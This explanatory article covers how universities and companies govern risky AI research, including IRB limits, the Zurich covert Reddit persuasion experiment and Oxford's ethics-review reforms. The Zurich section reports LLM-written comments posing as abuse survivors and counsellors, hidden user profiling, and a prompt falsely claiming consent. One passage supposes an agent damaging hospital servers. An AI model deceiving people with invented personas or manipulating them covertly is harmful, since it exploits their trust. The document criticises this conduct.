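# How universities and other decentralised institutions govern risky AI research

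## Who decides what AI research a university does

Universities govern research in artificial intelligence (AI) through many separate decisions, made by people who mostly do not answer to one another. A professor picks the question, a funder pays for the work, an ethics committee may review the plan, a conference or journal publishes the results, and governments set some limits. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a project as a whole is too dangerous to do. This hardly matters for most AI research, but it does matter when the work could hurt someone, whether a volunteer in an experiment or a person affected by the technology years later.

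The best-known control is the research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, which reviews research on human participants before it starts. Most AI research never goes before such a committee because it has no participants. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to read the 2021 to 2023 proceedings of two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, and found that roughly 9% of the papers collected new data from people. About a quarter of those papers reported an independent ethics review (54% at NeurIPS, 10% at AAAI). Some teams may have passed a review without mentioning it, though *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021), a survey of language-processing papers, treats that as unlikely, based on admittedly anecdotal evidence.

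### One project, from idea to release

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students want to build a model that can identify where a photograph was taken. They plan to train it on pictures people posted publicly on the web. Journalists could use such a model to check the caption on a war photograph, but a stalker could also use it to find someone's street.

The professor, as lead researcher, has the most power and makes the first decisions. She can drop the idea, leave pictures of private homes out of the training data, or decide in advance to keep the trained model off the internet. No general rule requires her to write down what could go wrong. The students can refuse to take part, though that is hard for those who will need a reference from her.

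A researcher's department controls office space, shared computers, hiring and promotion. The department head can talk her out of a project or make it inconvenient to pursue. An outright ban on a topic would be unusual at most universities, and the head often learns what a lab has been doing only when the paper appears.

The ethics committee has real authority over research within its remit. Under the American regulations as of June 2026 (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*), an IRB can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or suspend it later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials can still block an approved study, but they can't authorise one without the IRB's approval. The photograph project, though, has no participants so far. If the team later recruits two hundred people to compete against the model, the committee will review what the players agree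 to and what happens to their answers, but not what the finished model might do to everyone else.

Funders make their decisions early in a project, and they can attach conditions to a grant, as one Stanford programme does with its ethics review. They lose this power when a team can do the work with spare computing time or an older grant with broad terms.

Many American universities also have an export-control office, which works out whether sharing equipment, software or technical data with people abroad, or with foreign nationals on campus, needs a government licence. The licensing rules mostly don't cover ordinary research that the university intends to publish openly, so the photograph project would probably go ahead without any discussion with the office. That would change if a sponsor reserved the right to withhold the results, or if a partner was in a country under sanctions.

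The next check comes at publication, when reviewers for a conference or journal can reject the paper or ask for changes. NeurIPS also has its own ethics review. By then the model already exists. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, object to relying on such requirements because they apply only after the researchers have settled on their data, methods and partners. The team can also skip the conference and post the paper on its own website.

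Researchers can choose what to release, when to release it and to whom. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) treats these as separate decisions. The professor could describe her method but keep the trained model private, or give the model to a few newsrooms. If she puts it on a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, the company that runs the site can take it down under its terms of use, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

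A refusal at most of these points tends to redirect a project more than end it, because researchers can turn to other funders, conferences and hosts. Ethics committees have a similar weakness, since different committees can judge the same study differently. *Beyond Research Ethics* warns of "jurisdiction hopping", in which researchers take their work to wherever the rules are lighter.

### The same project in a company

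In a company, everyone who needs to agree belongs to one management chain. The company employs the researchers and owns both the computers and the result, so a manager can halt the photograph model at any time, even after it is finished. A university president has no comparable power. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. In a statement from the same year, quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google described reviewing its research for possible abuse before sharing it. Microsoft set up an ethics review programme for its research in 2013 which, according to Bernstein and colleagues, considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals.

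A company with a single chain of command can also start research that a university committee would have questioned. *Exploring Ethics* explains that American law does not always require IRB approval for company-led research, particularly when it has no federal funding. In 2012 Facebook's researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether moods spread from person to person, and relied on the site's general terms of service for consent. Journals typically ask for an ethics review of studies with human participants, but that only applies to research a company wants to publish.

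Some prominent researchers also criticised OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 as futile, or as a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya took no side on the case, but they worried that laboratories could use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, which would concentrate power in a few wealthy groups. A management chain is good at stopping what its managers want to stop, but outsiders can seldom check whether they want to stop the right things.

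### Why universities spread the power

The oldest reason is academic freedom, the principle that scholars choose their own questions and publish their answers without a superior's permission. It has even shaped the rules for research on people. In 1979 the US health department, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed that any institution it funded for research on people should put nearly all such research through an institutional review board (IRB), whoever paid for it. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the planned regulations. Almost 100 of them addressed this point, and most of those opposed it. Some called it an intrusion on academic freedom, and some argued that compulsory advance review was prior restraint, meaning censorship before the fact, and so breached the First Amendment. A minority replied that the same standards should apply whoever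 paid. The department's lawyers found no clear mandate in the statute for extending review to research it didn't fund, and HHS (1981) dropped the proposal.

That dispute was about experiments on people, where the case for review is about as strong as it can be. Anyone who proposes compulsory review of software, where there is no participant to protect, should expect the same objections to be stronger.

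Funding further decentralises decisions about research. Much university research runs on grants from government agencies, foundations and companies, which a professor wins for her own project. She owes the funder the work the grant promised, and her department may have had no say in it. AI projects also often involve several institutions. A paper can have authors at three universities and a company, none of which can give orders to the others. American regulations at least settle who reviews joint research on people. Each institution remains responsible for protecting the participants, but since January 2020 the US sites in a joint study have had to rely, with some exceptions, on a single IRB. There is no equivalent rule for joint projects without human participants.

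Under this arrangement, a researcher can test the products of a company that gives the university money, or publish a finding that embarrasses the president, without approval from anyone above her. One reviewer's bad judgement also does not settle a question for a whole field. But the arrangement lets through projects that no reviewer is clearly responsible for checking. The funder assumes that the ethics committee has looked at the project, the committee finds no human participants to protect, and the conference reviewer receives a finished paper and mainly judges its quality.

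### What an IRB is for

Institutional review boards (IRBs) are a little older than *The Belmont Report*, which people usually name as their source. The US health department already required committee review of the research it funded before Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974. That law, passed when research abuses were fresh in memory, created a national commission to work out the principles behind such review. In the Tuskegee study, researchers had observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. The commission published its conclusions in *The Belmont Report* in April 1979.

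The commission set out three principles and tied each to a practice. Respect for persons leads to informed consent. Beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and to do good where possible, leads to weighing risks against benefits. Justice governs the choice of subjects, so that the poor or the imprisoned do not carry the burdens of research for everyone else. In 1991 HHS and fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation based on these principles, known as the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed virtually unchanged until a revision in 2017, which took effect in January 2019. Further reform has slowed. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reported that the government had dismissed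 Molly Klote, director of the federal office that oversees the rule, after six months in the post. She had been arranging a study of provisions in the 2017 revision that she thought lacked evidence.

The Common Rule covers human-subjects research, and both halves of that phrase have definitions. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

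- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that can readily identify the person.

Whether an IRB reviews an AI project depends largely on what the project is about. Bernstein and colleagues write that IRBs like Stanford's do not count a project as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour, and that most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review. Workers who label data online are a harder case because researchers interact with them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that whether these workers are human subjects depends on whether the analysis concerns them or only the material they labelled.

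The photograph project mostly falls outside this definition, because the team interacts with nobody and pictures that people have posted publicly are mostly not private information. Even if some of them were private, one provision exempts research that reuses publicly available identifiable information. Another exempts research in which the researcher records the data in a form that does not identify anyone and does not try to re-identify or contact them. HHS already exempted most studies of existing records in 1981, long before models were trained on web data.

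Published papers show how routinely AI research goes ahead without IRB review. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) uses Folktables, a collection of data from US census surveys. The paper answers "N/A" to the question about IRB approval on its publication checklist, because the study analysed public benchmark data and collected nothing new from participants. The rule allows that answer, so no committee had to be told about the study, even though real people filled in the surveys. *STRABLE* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods on tables that contain text, gives the same answer for much the same reason.

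Researchers could also avoid ethics oversight deliberately, by splitting one study in two, as Kaushik and colleagues describe. One team collects data about workers and publishes an anonymised version without analysing it. Another team, or the same one, then analyses the public data. Under some universities' policies neither half needs ethics oversight, although the single study would have, and the workers are treated the same way in both cases. However, Kaushik and colleagues point out that when a study does involve human subjects, the researchers cannot declare it exempt themselves; the IRB has to certify that.

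### The effects an IRB leaves aside

Even when an IRB does review an AI project, under the Common Rule it should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (the rule's example is an effect on public policy) among the risks. Under the same paragraph of the rule, the board weighs the importance of the knowledge that a study may produce. The expected value of that knowledge can therefore help justify the study, even though the board cannot count the harm that someone might later do with it.

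*The Belmont Report* considered the risks and benefits of research more broadly, including those to subjects' families and society at large, though it gave special weight to those affecting the subjects. It left policy on social experiments to a later body.

The exclusion has some justification. An IRB needs only five members, at least one of them from outside the sciences and one from outside the institution. Such a group has no special ability to forecast what a technology will do in ten years, and if it could reject a study for its political consequences, it would be close to the censor that the objectors feared in 1979. But Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* reports a growing view among critics that the clause restricts IRBs unnecessarily, because research on people often affects communities and public health in ways that a board cannot in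 good conscience ignore. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* goes further and calls for IRB oversight of big-data research even when it recruits no one and uses no identifiable data.

SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on these rules, made a more modest proposal in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. It recommended that IRBs identify and try to reduce risks to living people whom a study endangers, even if they do not meet the definition of a subject. That would cover a bystander, but it is much less clear that it would cover everyone who might one day appear in a photograph.

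Universities can also choose to review more research. In August 2025 the University of Washington reinterpreted "human subject" for AI research that its medical school leads and that enrols its patients or uses its medical data. Some projects on de-identified data that previously didn't need IRB review now do. The university's stated reason is that someone might re-identify the patients, so the change still aims to protect the people in the data.

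### Kinds of harm

The photograph model could do harm in several ways, and different people are in a position to prevent each of them.

The IRB exists to prevent harm to participants. An experiment can deceive people, distress them or expose their secrets. People whose posts or records end up in a training set face similar risks, although the Common Rule often does not count them as subjects.

Research can also harm a group, including members who never took part. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* describes how findings about a minority or a stigmatised illness can damage everyone who shares the trait, in ways that are hard to measure and reverse. A model that was unusually good at working out where photographs from refugee camps were taken could harm refugees as a group without identifying anyone. Harm that research results do to groups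 or to society, as distinct from the study's participants, is usually called societal harm.

Some societal harm comes from the ordinary, lawful use of systems that work as their makers intended. Bernstein and colleagues cite research on systems that, working as designed, deny loans, bail or housing to Black people and other groups. If insurers began checking every customer's holiday pictures against their claims, this might be lawful but still leave most people worse off.

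Misuse occurs when someone else deliberately uses the results to do harm, as the stalker would. Knowledge or technology that can serve both good and bad ends is called dual-use, and the photograph model plainly is. For misuse, how the model is released matters a good deal, because a stalker who has to rebuild it from a written description may give up.

Capable AI systems can cause accidents even when nobody intends harm. For example, a team might ask an AI agent, a program that can take a long series of actions without supervision, to find faults in test software, and the agent might damage a hospital's servers on the same network. This can happen in the laboratory, months before a conference has a paper to review or a host has a file to take down.

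## Zurich: an AI persuasion experiment that ignored its ethics committee's advice

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers who gave their affiliation as the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum and let the people they argued with assume that a person had written them. Unlike most AI research, the study went to an ethics committee, because it was research on living people. The committee told the researchers about the main problems months before the first comment appeared, but it could only give advice, and the researchers did not follow it.

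### The experiment

The forum, r/changemyview, has almost four million users. People post an opinion and ask others to argue them out of it, and when a reply changes their mind they publicly award it a "delta". This makes the forum very convenient for studying persuasion, because researchers can see which replies worked.

The researchers wanted to know how well large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, persuade people outside the laboratory. In their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they criticise many earlier experiments for relying on paid participants who knew they were being observed.

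Their software selected new posts that a model could answer without information about events after 2023, and assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. Under "Generic", the models received only the post. Under "Personalization", another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Under "Community Aligned", the replies came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas. For each post the system wrote sixteen candidate replies, and an AI judge picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. The researchers said they read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

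Some comments included an invented life story. One account posed as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at fifteen. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) also listed the personas of a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes a prompt the researchers had planned, with two instructions that seem hard to reconcile: the model could not lie about facts, but it could make up a persona and past experiences.

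The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478 observations.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
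| Personalization | The post and a guessed profile of its author | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community Aligned | The post, plus extra training on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Ordinary direct replies by users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers described this as three to six times the human rate. That comparison favours the AI, because the human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who dashed off a line, while each AI reply had been selected from sixteen candidates. When the researchers compared their results with individual users, the Generic and Personalization conditions still outperformed about 96% and 98% of the forum's most successful debaters, respectively, so the advantage is probably not just an artefact of the average. However, users give up nothing by awarding a delta, and the study did not check whether their new opinions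 lasted.

The small gap between Generic and Personalization matters more for the ethics of the study than the comparison with humans. Profiling people from their posting history was the most intrusive thing the researchers did, and it raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within random variation. That is a difference of two deltas if the conditions were about equal in size.

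The researchers also wrote that no user had ever voiced a suspicion of AI, which they took as a hint that networks of bots could blend into online communities. However, Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the team launched 34 accounts and that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their comments without telling the account holders. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

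### What the committee saw

In April 2024 the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed an application for a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. Only one of the project's four studies used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokeswoman said in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. She added that such recommendations are not legally binding and that the researchers are responsible for what they do.

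The second recommendation, to inform participants as much as possible, leaves room for interpretation. A researcher who thinks any disclosure would ruin the study could take it to mean informing nobody. The third, to comply fully with the forum's rules, was impossible to meet in this experiment because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. A committee with the power to refuse would have had to reject the covert design or drop this condition. This committee set the condition but had no power to enforce it.

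The study also seems to have changed after the review. According to the moderators, who had corresponded with the team, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has fully defined each study. This suits a project with four parts, but it means the committee may have reviewed a milder experiment than the one that took place.

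Even so, the researchers wrote in their draft that the ethics committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number, 24.04.01. They probably used the word "approved" because it is conventional in papers and they had completed the required procedure, since the committee could only give an opinion and had given one. But readers will take "approved" to mean that the committee was content with the study. Neither they nor the journals that rely on such statements can tell from the word whether the committee could have said no, or whether the researchers did what it asked.

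The university later gave another reason why it had no control over the study. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning it gave the principal investigator, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of users but did not know whether to investigate the university or individual researchers. An employer has little power to enforce its review decisions once a researcher leaves, and in this case the researchers kept citing the university's approval after the university says they had left.

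Binding review alone might not have prevented all this. An American IRB could at least have made the third recommendation a condition of approval, but its vote would have covered only what the application described. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that, had she been on the committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A committee with the power to refuse would also have needed to require the researchers to return when they changed the design.

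### The argument for deceiving people

The researchers had a serious argument for not telling people they were talking to a machine. A government or company using AI to sway opinion in secret would not tell them either, and people who know may react differently. The researchers said "an unaware setting was necessary" to find out how well such a campaign would work. They told the moderators that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their own views.

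Researchers have long disagreed about how much deception is acceptable. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on experiments with covert bots, contrasts psychology, which permits deception if the benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth, with economics, which generally forbids it. The paper also distinguishes omitting information from saying something false, which people tend to find worse. Not mentioning that an AI wrote a comment might count as omission, but claiming to be a rape survivor was a false statement, and the experiment could have hidden the AI without it. The researchers could reply that real propagandists also invent people, but that reasoning would justify almost anything a propagandist might do.

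Hurst gave more practical tests for research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the study. Participants should be told about the study as soon as possible afterwards and be able to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school before working there.

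The university initially sided with the researchers and told the moderators that the risk of trauma and similar harms was minimal. Hurst thought that the fake trauma therapist alone probably took the study out of the low-risk category. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, said in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the forum's reaction was itself evidence of harm. That argument is a little too broad, because any study that people found out about and disliked would then count as harmful. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University made the stronger point that the forum works only if people trust that they are debating with other people, which they may now doubt. Researchers will not detect that kind of damage by checking each comment for harmful content.

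Even the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' right to study technology companies, condemned the experiment. In a statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, it said that the researchers had wronged the people they may have manipulated, the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated, the forum, and other scientists who depend on public trust.

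The researchers knew that the forum banned AI comments but did not ask the moderators for permission, which the moderators say they would have refused. The moderators objected to a team manipulating members without asking, but they are open to research. One of them told Retraction Watch that they are happy to give data and help to researchers who approach them first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part.

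The team's prompt for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media printed the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In Coleman's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals asked whether chatbots now have better ethics than universities.

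### Whether people could have consented

Most of the argument depends on whether the researchers could have answered their question another way. The moderators thought they could, and noted that OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method is harmless to users, but it measures something different, because researchers cannot tell from replies to old comments how people would have answered a new one.

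In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin said that the Zurich finding fits the results of earlier laboratory experiments with volunteers. The article mentions one in which believers in conspiracy theories chatted with an AI, and about a quarter of them gave up their belief after three exchanges. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal Science has since flagged that paper while it evaluates corrected results, although these match the original in direction and size.

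Later studies with recruited participants are larger and in some ways bolder than the Zurich one:

- *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) set AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others, over 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and it was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.
- Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on behaviour, so a study that measures only opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do. The same caution applies to deltas.
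- *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested persuasion towards potentially false beliefs. Its participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that what they read might be inaccurate, and those who had heard the case for a conspiracy got a corrective debriefing before they left.

This evidence shows that AI can persuade people who have agreed to a conversation. The Zurich researchers could still object that none of it measures covert persuasion in ordinary life, and until recently that objection was mostly right.

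*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested covert persuasion with consent. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered American voters to use it for everyday tasks, after warning them that they might encounter persuasive information. Four weeks later, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into groups. For one group, the chatbot began to argue against the user's own opinion of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In an imaginary referendum, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation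 by 21.

The Zurich team was right that results from artificial settings can mislead. But Velez and colleagues showed this with participants' consent, and found that the usual experiments probably exaggerate the danger. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features that steered conversations towards the economy. Those who did encounter one changed their views only slightly. The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia both classed the study as exempt.

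It does not settle everything, because the participants knew that they were in a study, and a chatbot that slips in a remark about basic income differs from a fake stranger on a forum where people have asked for counter-arguments. A closer match would be to ask members of a willing forum to agree that, at some point in the next few months, some of the accounts they meet will be AI. The volunteers would be unusual people and a bit more suspicious than most, so the estimate would be less accurate, but Velez and colleagues had much the same problem and still got a useful answer. A study with consent cannot measure the effect on people who have no idea that an experiment is possible. The case for the Zurich design depends on that extra realism, which would have to be worth a great deal to justify running the experiment on a community that had forbidden it.

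### Warning, withdrawal and an unfinished investigation

In March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators about the study and asked to inform the forum. The moderators instead filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologise, review how the study had been allowed to go ahead, and advise against publication.

The chair of the faculty's ethics committee replied that the university had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator, and that the committee would apply stricter scrutiny in future. The committee had no legal power to stop publication, and the university thought suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings. The moderators disagreed because they thought publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. On 26 April 2025, they told the forum everything except the researchers' names.

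Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said this was their own choice. The researchers said that they had permanently stopped using the data and apologised for the distress they had caused. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. One of the researchers told a colleague at Zurich that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

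Outsiders had some leverage only over publication, and public anger stopped the paper from being published, which the committee could not do. By then, the experiment had already been run on the forum's users. Without publication, other scientists will probably never check the results properly, although Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft.

The university said in 2025 that it would investigate the case and critically examine its review process. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the outcome or any new rules. The faculty's committee had announced plans to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. In this case, the moderators would have clearly refused if asked. But the committee had already told the researchers in April 2024 to follow the platform's rules, and nothing in its announcement would require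 future teams to follow its advice.

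## Oxford: adapting the existing ethics committee to AI

The University of Oxford has tried to make its existing ethics committees better at judging AI research. Unlike Zurich's faculty committee, they can stop a study. Under Oxford's *Research Ethics Policy* (2026), researchers need a "favourable opinion" from a committee before they start, and another before they make any substantial change. Anyone who knowingly defies a committee loses the university's cover against legal claims and may face a misconduct investigation. At Oxford, the Zurich team would have had to go back to the committee before switching to personalised arguments.

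In 2023 Oxford's central ethics committee began to ask whether its policies and procedures suited the growing number of projects that use or develop AI. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. Few universities have published anything similar. It is an insiders' account, though, since the University of Oxford's *Central University Research Ethics Committee* page lists Angeliki Kerasidou as a member.

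### How Oxford divides the work

The Central University Research Ethics Committee (CUREC) sets policy and oversees the system but leaves the review of individual projects to subcommittees. One covers the medical sciences, another the social sciences and humanities, and the Oxford Tropical Research Ethics Committee mainly handles medical research outside the EU. The first two delegate some applications to departmental committees. Studies that legally require National Health Service (NHS) review go to the NHS's own ethics service instead.

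The medical and social science committees each have at least three external members, volunteers with no formal connection to Oxford. The committees meet at least three times a year and do the rest of their work by correspondence. A low-risk project often goes only to the chair and the committee's staff, while the full committee examines projects that involve, for example, deception or vulnerable people. How closely an AI project is examined therefore depends largely on how its risk is assessed.

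The committees review research involving living participants and their personal data, human tissue, or changes to people's surroundings. The photograph project might need review at Oxford if the committee regarded the people in the pictures as participants. A team that trained a model only on chemical data would usually have no reason to apply.

### What the workshop found

CUREC first read existing guidance and invited outside speakers. It then asked OxSTAI, an Oxford-based network of researchers working on AI in health and care, to run a half-day workshop in March 2024. The organisers chose people from medicine, computer science, statistics, engineering, social science, law and philosophy, along with representatives of CUREC and its subcommittees. Some participants built AI systems and others only used them.

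The event opened with two introductory talks. Four committee members and four researchers who had applied for ethics approval then gave prepared answers to two questions: what works and what doesn't in the current process, and what might fix the problems. A general discussion followed. CUREC's ethics lead and one of the organisers turned the notes into recommendations, which the participants refined and approved.

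This was a sensible way to learn what frustrates researchers and reviewers, but it did not measure how well the committees performed. Kerasidou and colleagues don't report how many AI projects the committees had reviewed, how long the reviews took, or whether any approved project had gone wrong. They also don't mention any patients or members of the public among the participants.

The participants broadly agreed that AI does not need its own ethical principles. They were mainly unsure who should be responsible for what a system produces if it learns in ways its users can't follow. Some replied that researchers take on that responsibility when they choose to use the system. That seems right for a university, since it can discipline researchers but not AI systems.

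Participants were less happy with the timing of reviews, because a team may get approval for one technique and then find a better one before the study begins. They wanted faster advice and some way to follow a project as it changes. They also worried that committees would treat every application that mentions AI as high-risk. Testing a new diagnostic system with patients probably deserves a full review, but using a model to help turn research findings into art probably doesn't. Another example was adversarial learning, in which researchers attack a model with malicious inputs, or develop a "bad" one, to make AI systems more robust. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system is for and whose data it uses.

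Participants made less progress on indirect effects, such as energy use. Some argued that a project should show enough value to justify the electricity it uses. But nobody had a method for comparing the value of a cancer study with that of an art project, and it wasn't clear whether an ethics committee or a funder should make the comparison.

The workshop produced seven recommendations. The right-hand column gives CUREC's progress as Kerasidou and colleagues reported it in December 2025.

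| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Sort AI research into types, set criteria for high and low risk, and update them periodically | No specific step reported |
| Create a Specialist Advisory Panel of AI experts from several disciplines | Under way |
| Train committee members | Under consideration |
| Work with researchers and public groups on clear explanations of AI for participants | No specific step reported |
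| Keep a register of studies that develop or use AI, with the outcomes of their reviews | Under way |
| Try a "rolling review" of projects likely to change a lot | CUREC was monitoring applications to see if it would help |
| Evaluate rolling review, including whether existing amendments and annual reports could do the same job | Would follow a trial |

Oxford's February 2026 research ethics policy names a "Technical Advisory Panel" alongside the subcommittees. This is probably the panel that the workshop wanted, but the policy does not describe its job and never mentions AI. It also does not introduce rolling review. Subcommittees may ask for annual reports, and researchers must submit changes for approval, which depends on researchers noticing that a change matters. Replacing one language model with a newer one may feel like a software update, even if patients' answers then go to a different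 company.

Progress has been slow. More than two years after CUREC began its review, Oxford had a panel and a register in preparation, but no published criteria for distinguishing high-risk AI projects from low-risk ones. Kerasidou and colleagues note that generative AI became much more common in research between the workshop and the publication of their paper. The policy is next scheduled for review in early 2029.

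The register may be the most useful of these changes. If Oxford publishes what it learns, other universities could see how often AI projects change after approval and whether committees are too strict with them. At present, both claims are based on the impressions of people involved.

### Advice from outside

CUREC had read *Looking before we leap* (2022), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI. The institute held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It did this before ChatGPT was released, but found many of the problems that Oxford later found. Committee members were often unpaid and short of time and training, and they reviewed projects once, before the research began, although many harms became visible only later.

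The institute also listed controversial AI research that had passed institutional review, including image-recognition systems that supposedly identified gay people or criminals. Review did little to help in such cases because ethics committees traditionally consider how researchers will treat their subjects rather than what others might do with the results.

*Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a much broader study that the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in September 2026, includes a good example of a review that came too early. A university committee in New Zealand approved a researcher's use of chest X-rays from a public health service. The researcher removed the patients' identities and made the images available to scientists worldwide. A later project, which the committee could hardly have assessed because nobody had proposed it at the time of the review,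 showed that X-rays of the same person could be linked. Anyone who held identified images of these patients could therefore work out who they were, and the original data set had to be withdrawn.

WHO adds that international guidelines already call for continuing review of studies under way, but that committees often neglect it because they lack the resources. Oxford's idea of rolling review is the same check under a new name, so a committee that can't find the time to check on its current projects won't manage it either, unless the university also pays for staff or limits the check to a few projects.

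All three sets of recommendations include better training, access to outside expertise and more attention to risky projects after the first approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested separate reviews when researchers collect data and when they publish. Under all three, funders and other bodies would also share the work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, Oxford's participants and WHO differ on whether the existing principles are good enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that principles built around doctors and patients fit poorly when a researcher may never meet the people in a data set, and it called for a "Belmont 2.0". Oxford's participants were content with the existing principles. WHO wants standards to develop, but expects that AI may eventually become so ordinary in health research that it needs no separate guidance. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Oxford also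 accepts that committees need help applying consent and privacy to large data sets.

A more practical disagreement is over whether ethics committees should assess societal harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that they ask researchers for statements about the broader effects of their work. Oxford's workshop discussed those effects but made no recommendation, and Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and the committees that control access to data may be better placed to judge them. WHO warns that a wider mandate could overwhelm ethics committees, but it also suggests that they consider where a company might deploy a technology and whether patients could afford it.

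WHO is also more willing to impose oversight on modest projects. It outlines four levels of risk, modelled on the EU's AI Act, but does not prescribe which studies committees should review. Even research in the lower levels might get a quick review, because a badly designed study can mislead other scientists even if it endangers no one. Oxford's participants would probably accept a quick review but object to an ethics committee judging their statistics. But WHO says some uses of machine learning, such as a more sophisticated regression on existing data, may need no ethics review.

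### Should an ethics committee judge harm to groups?

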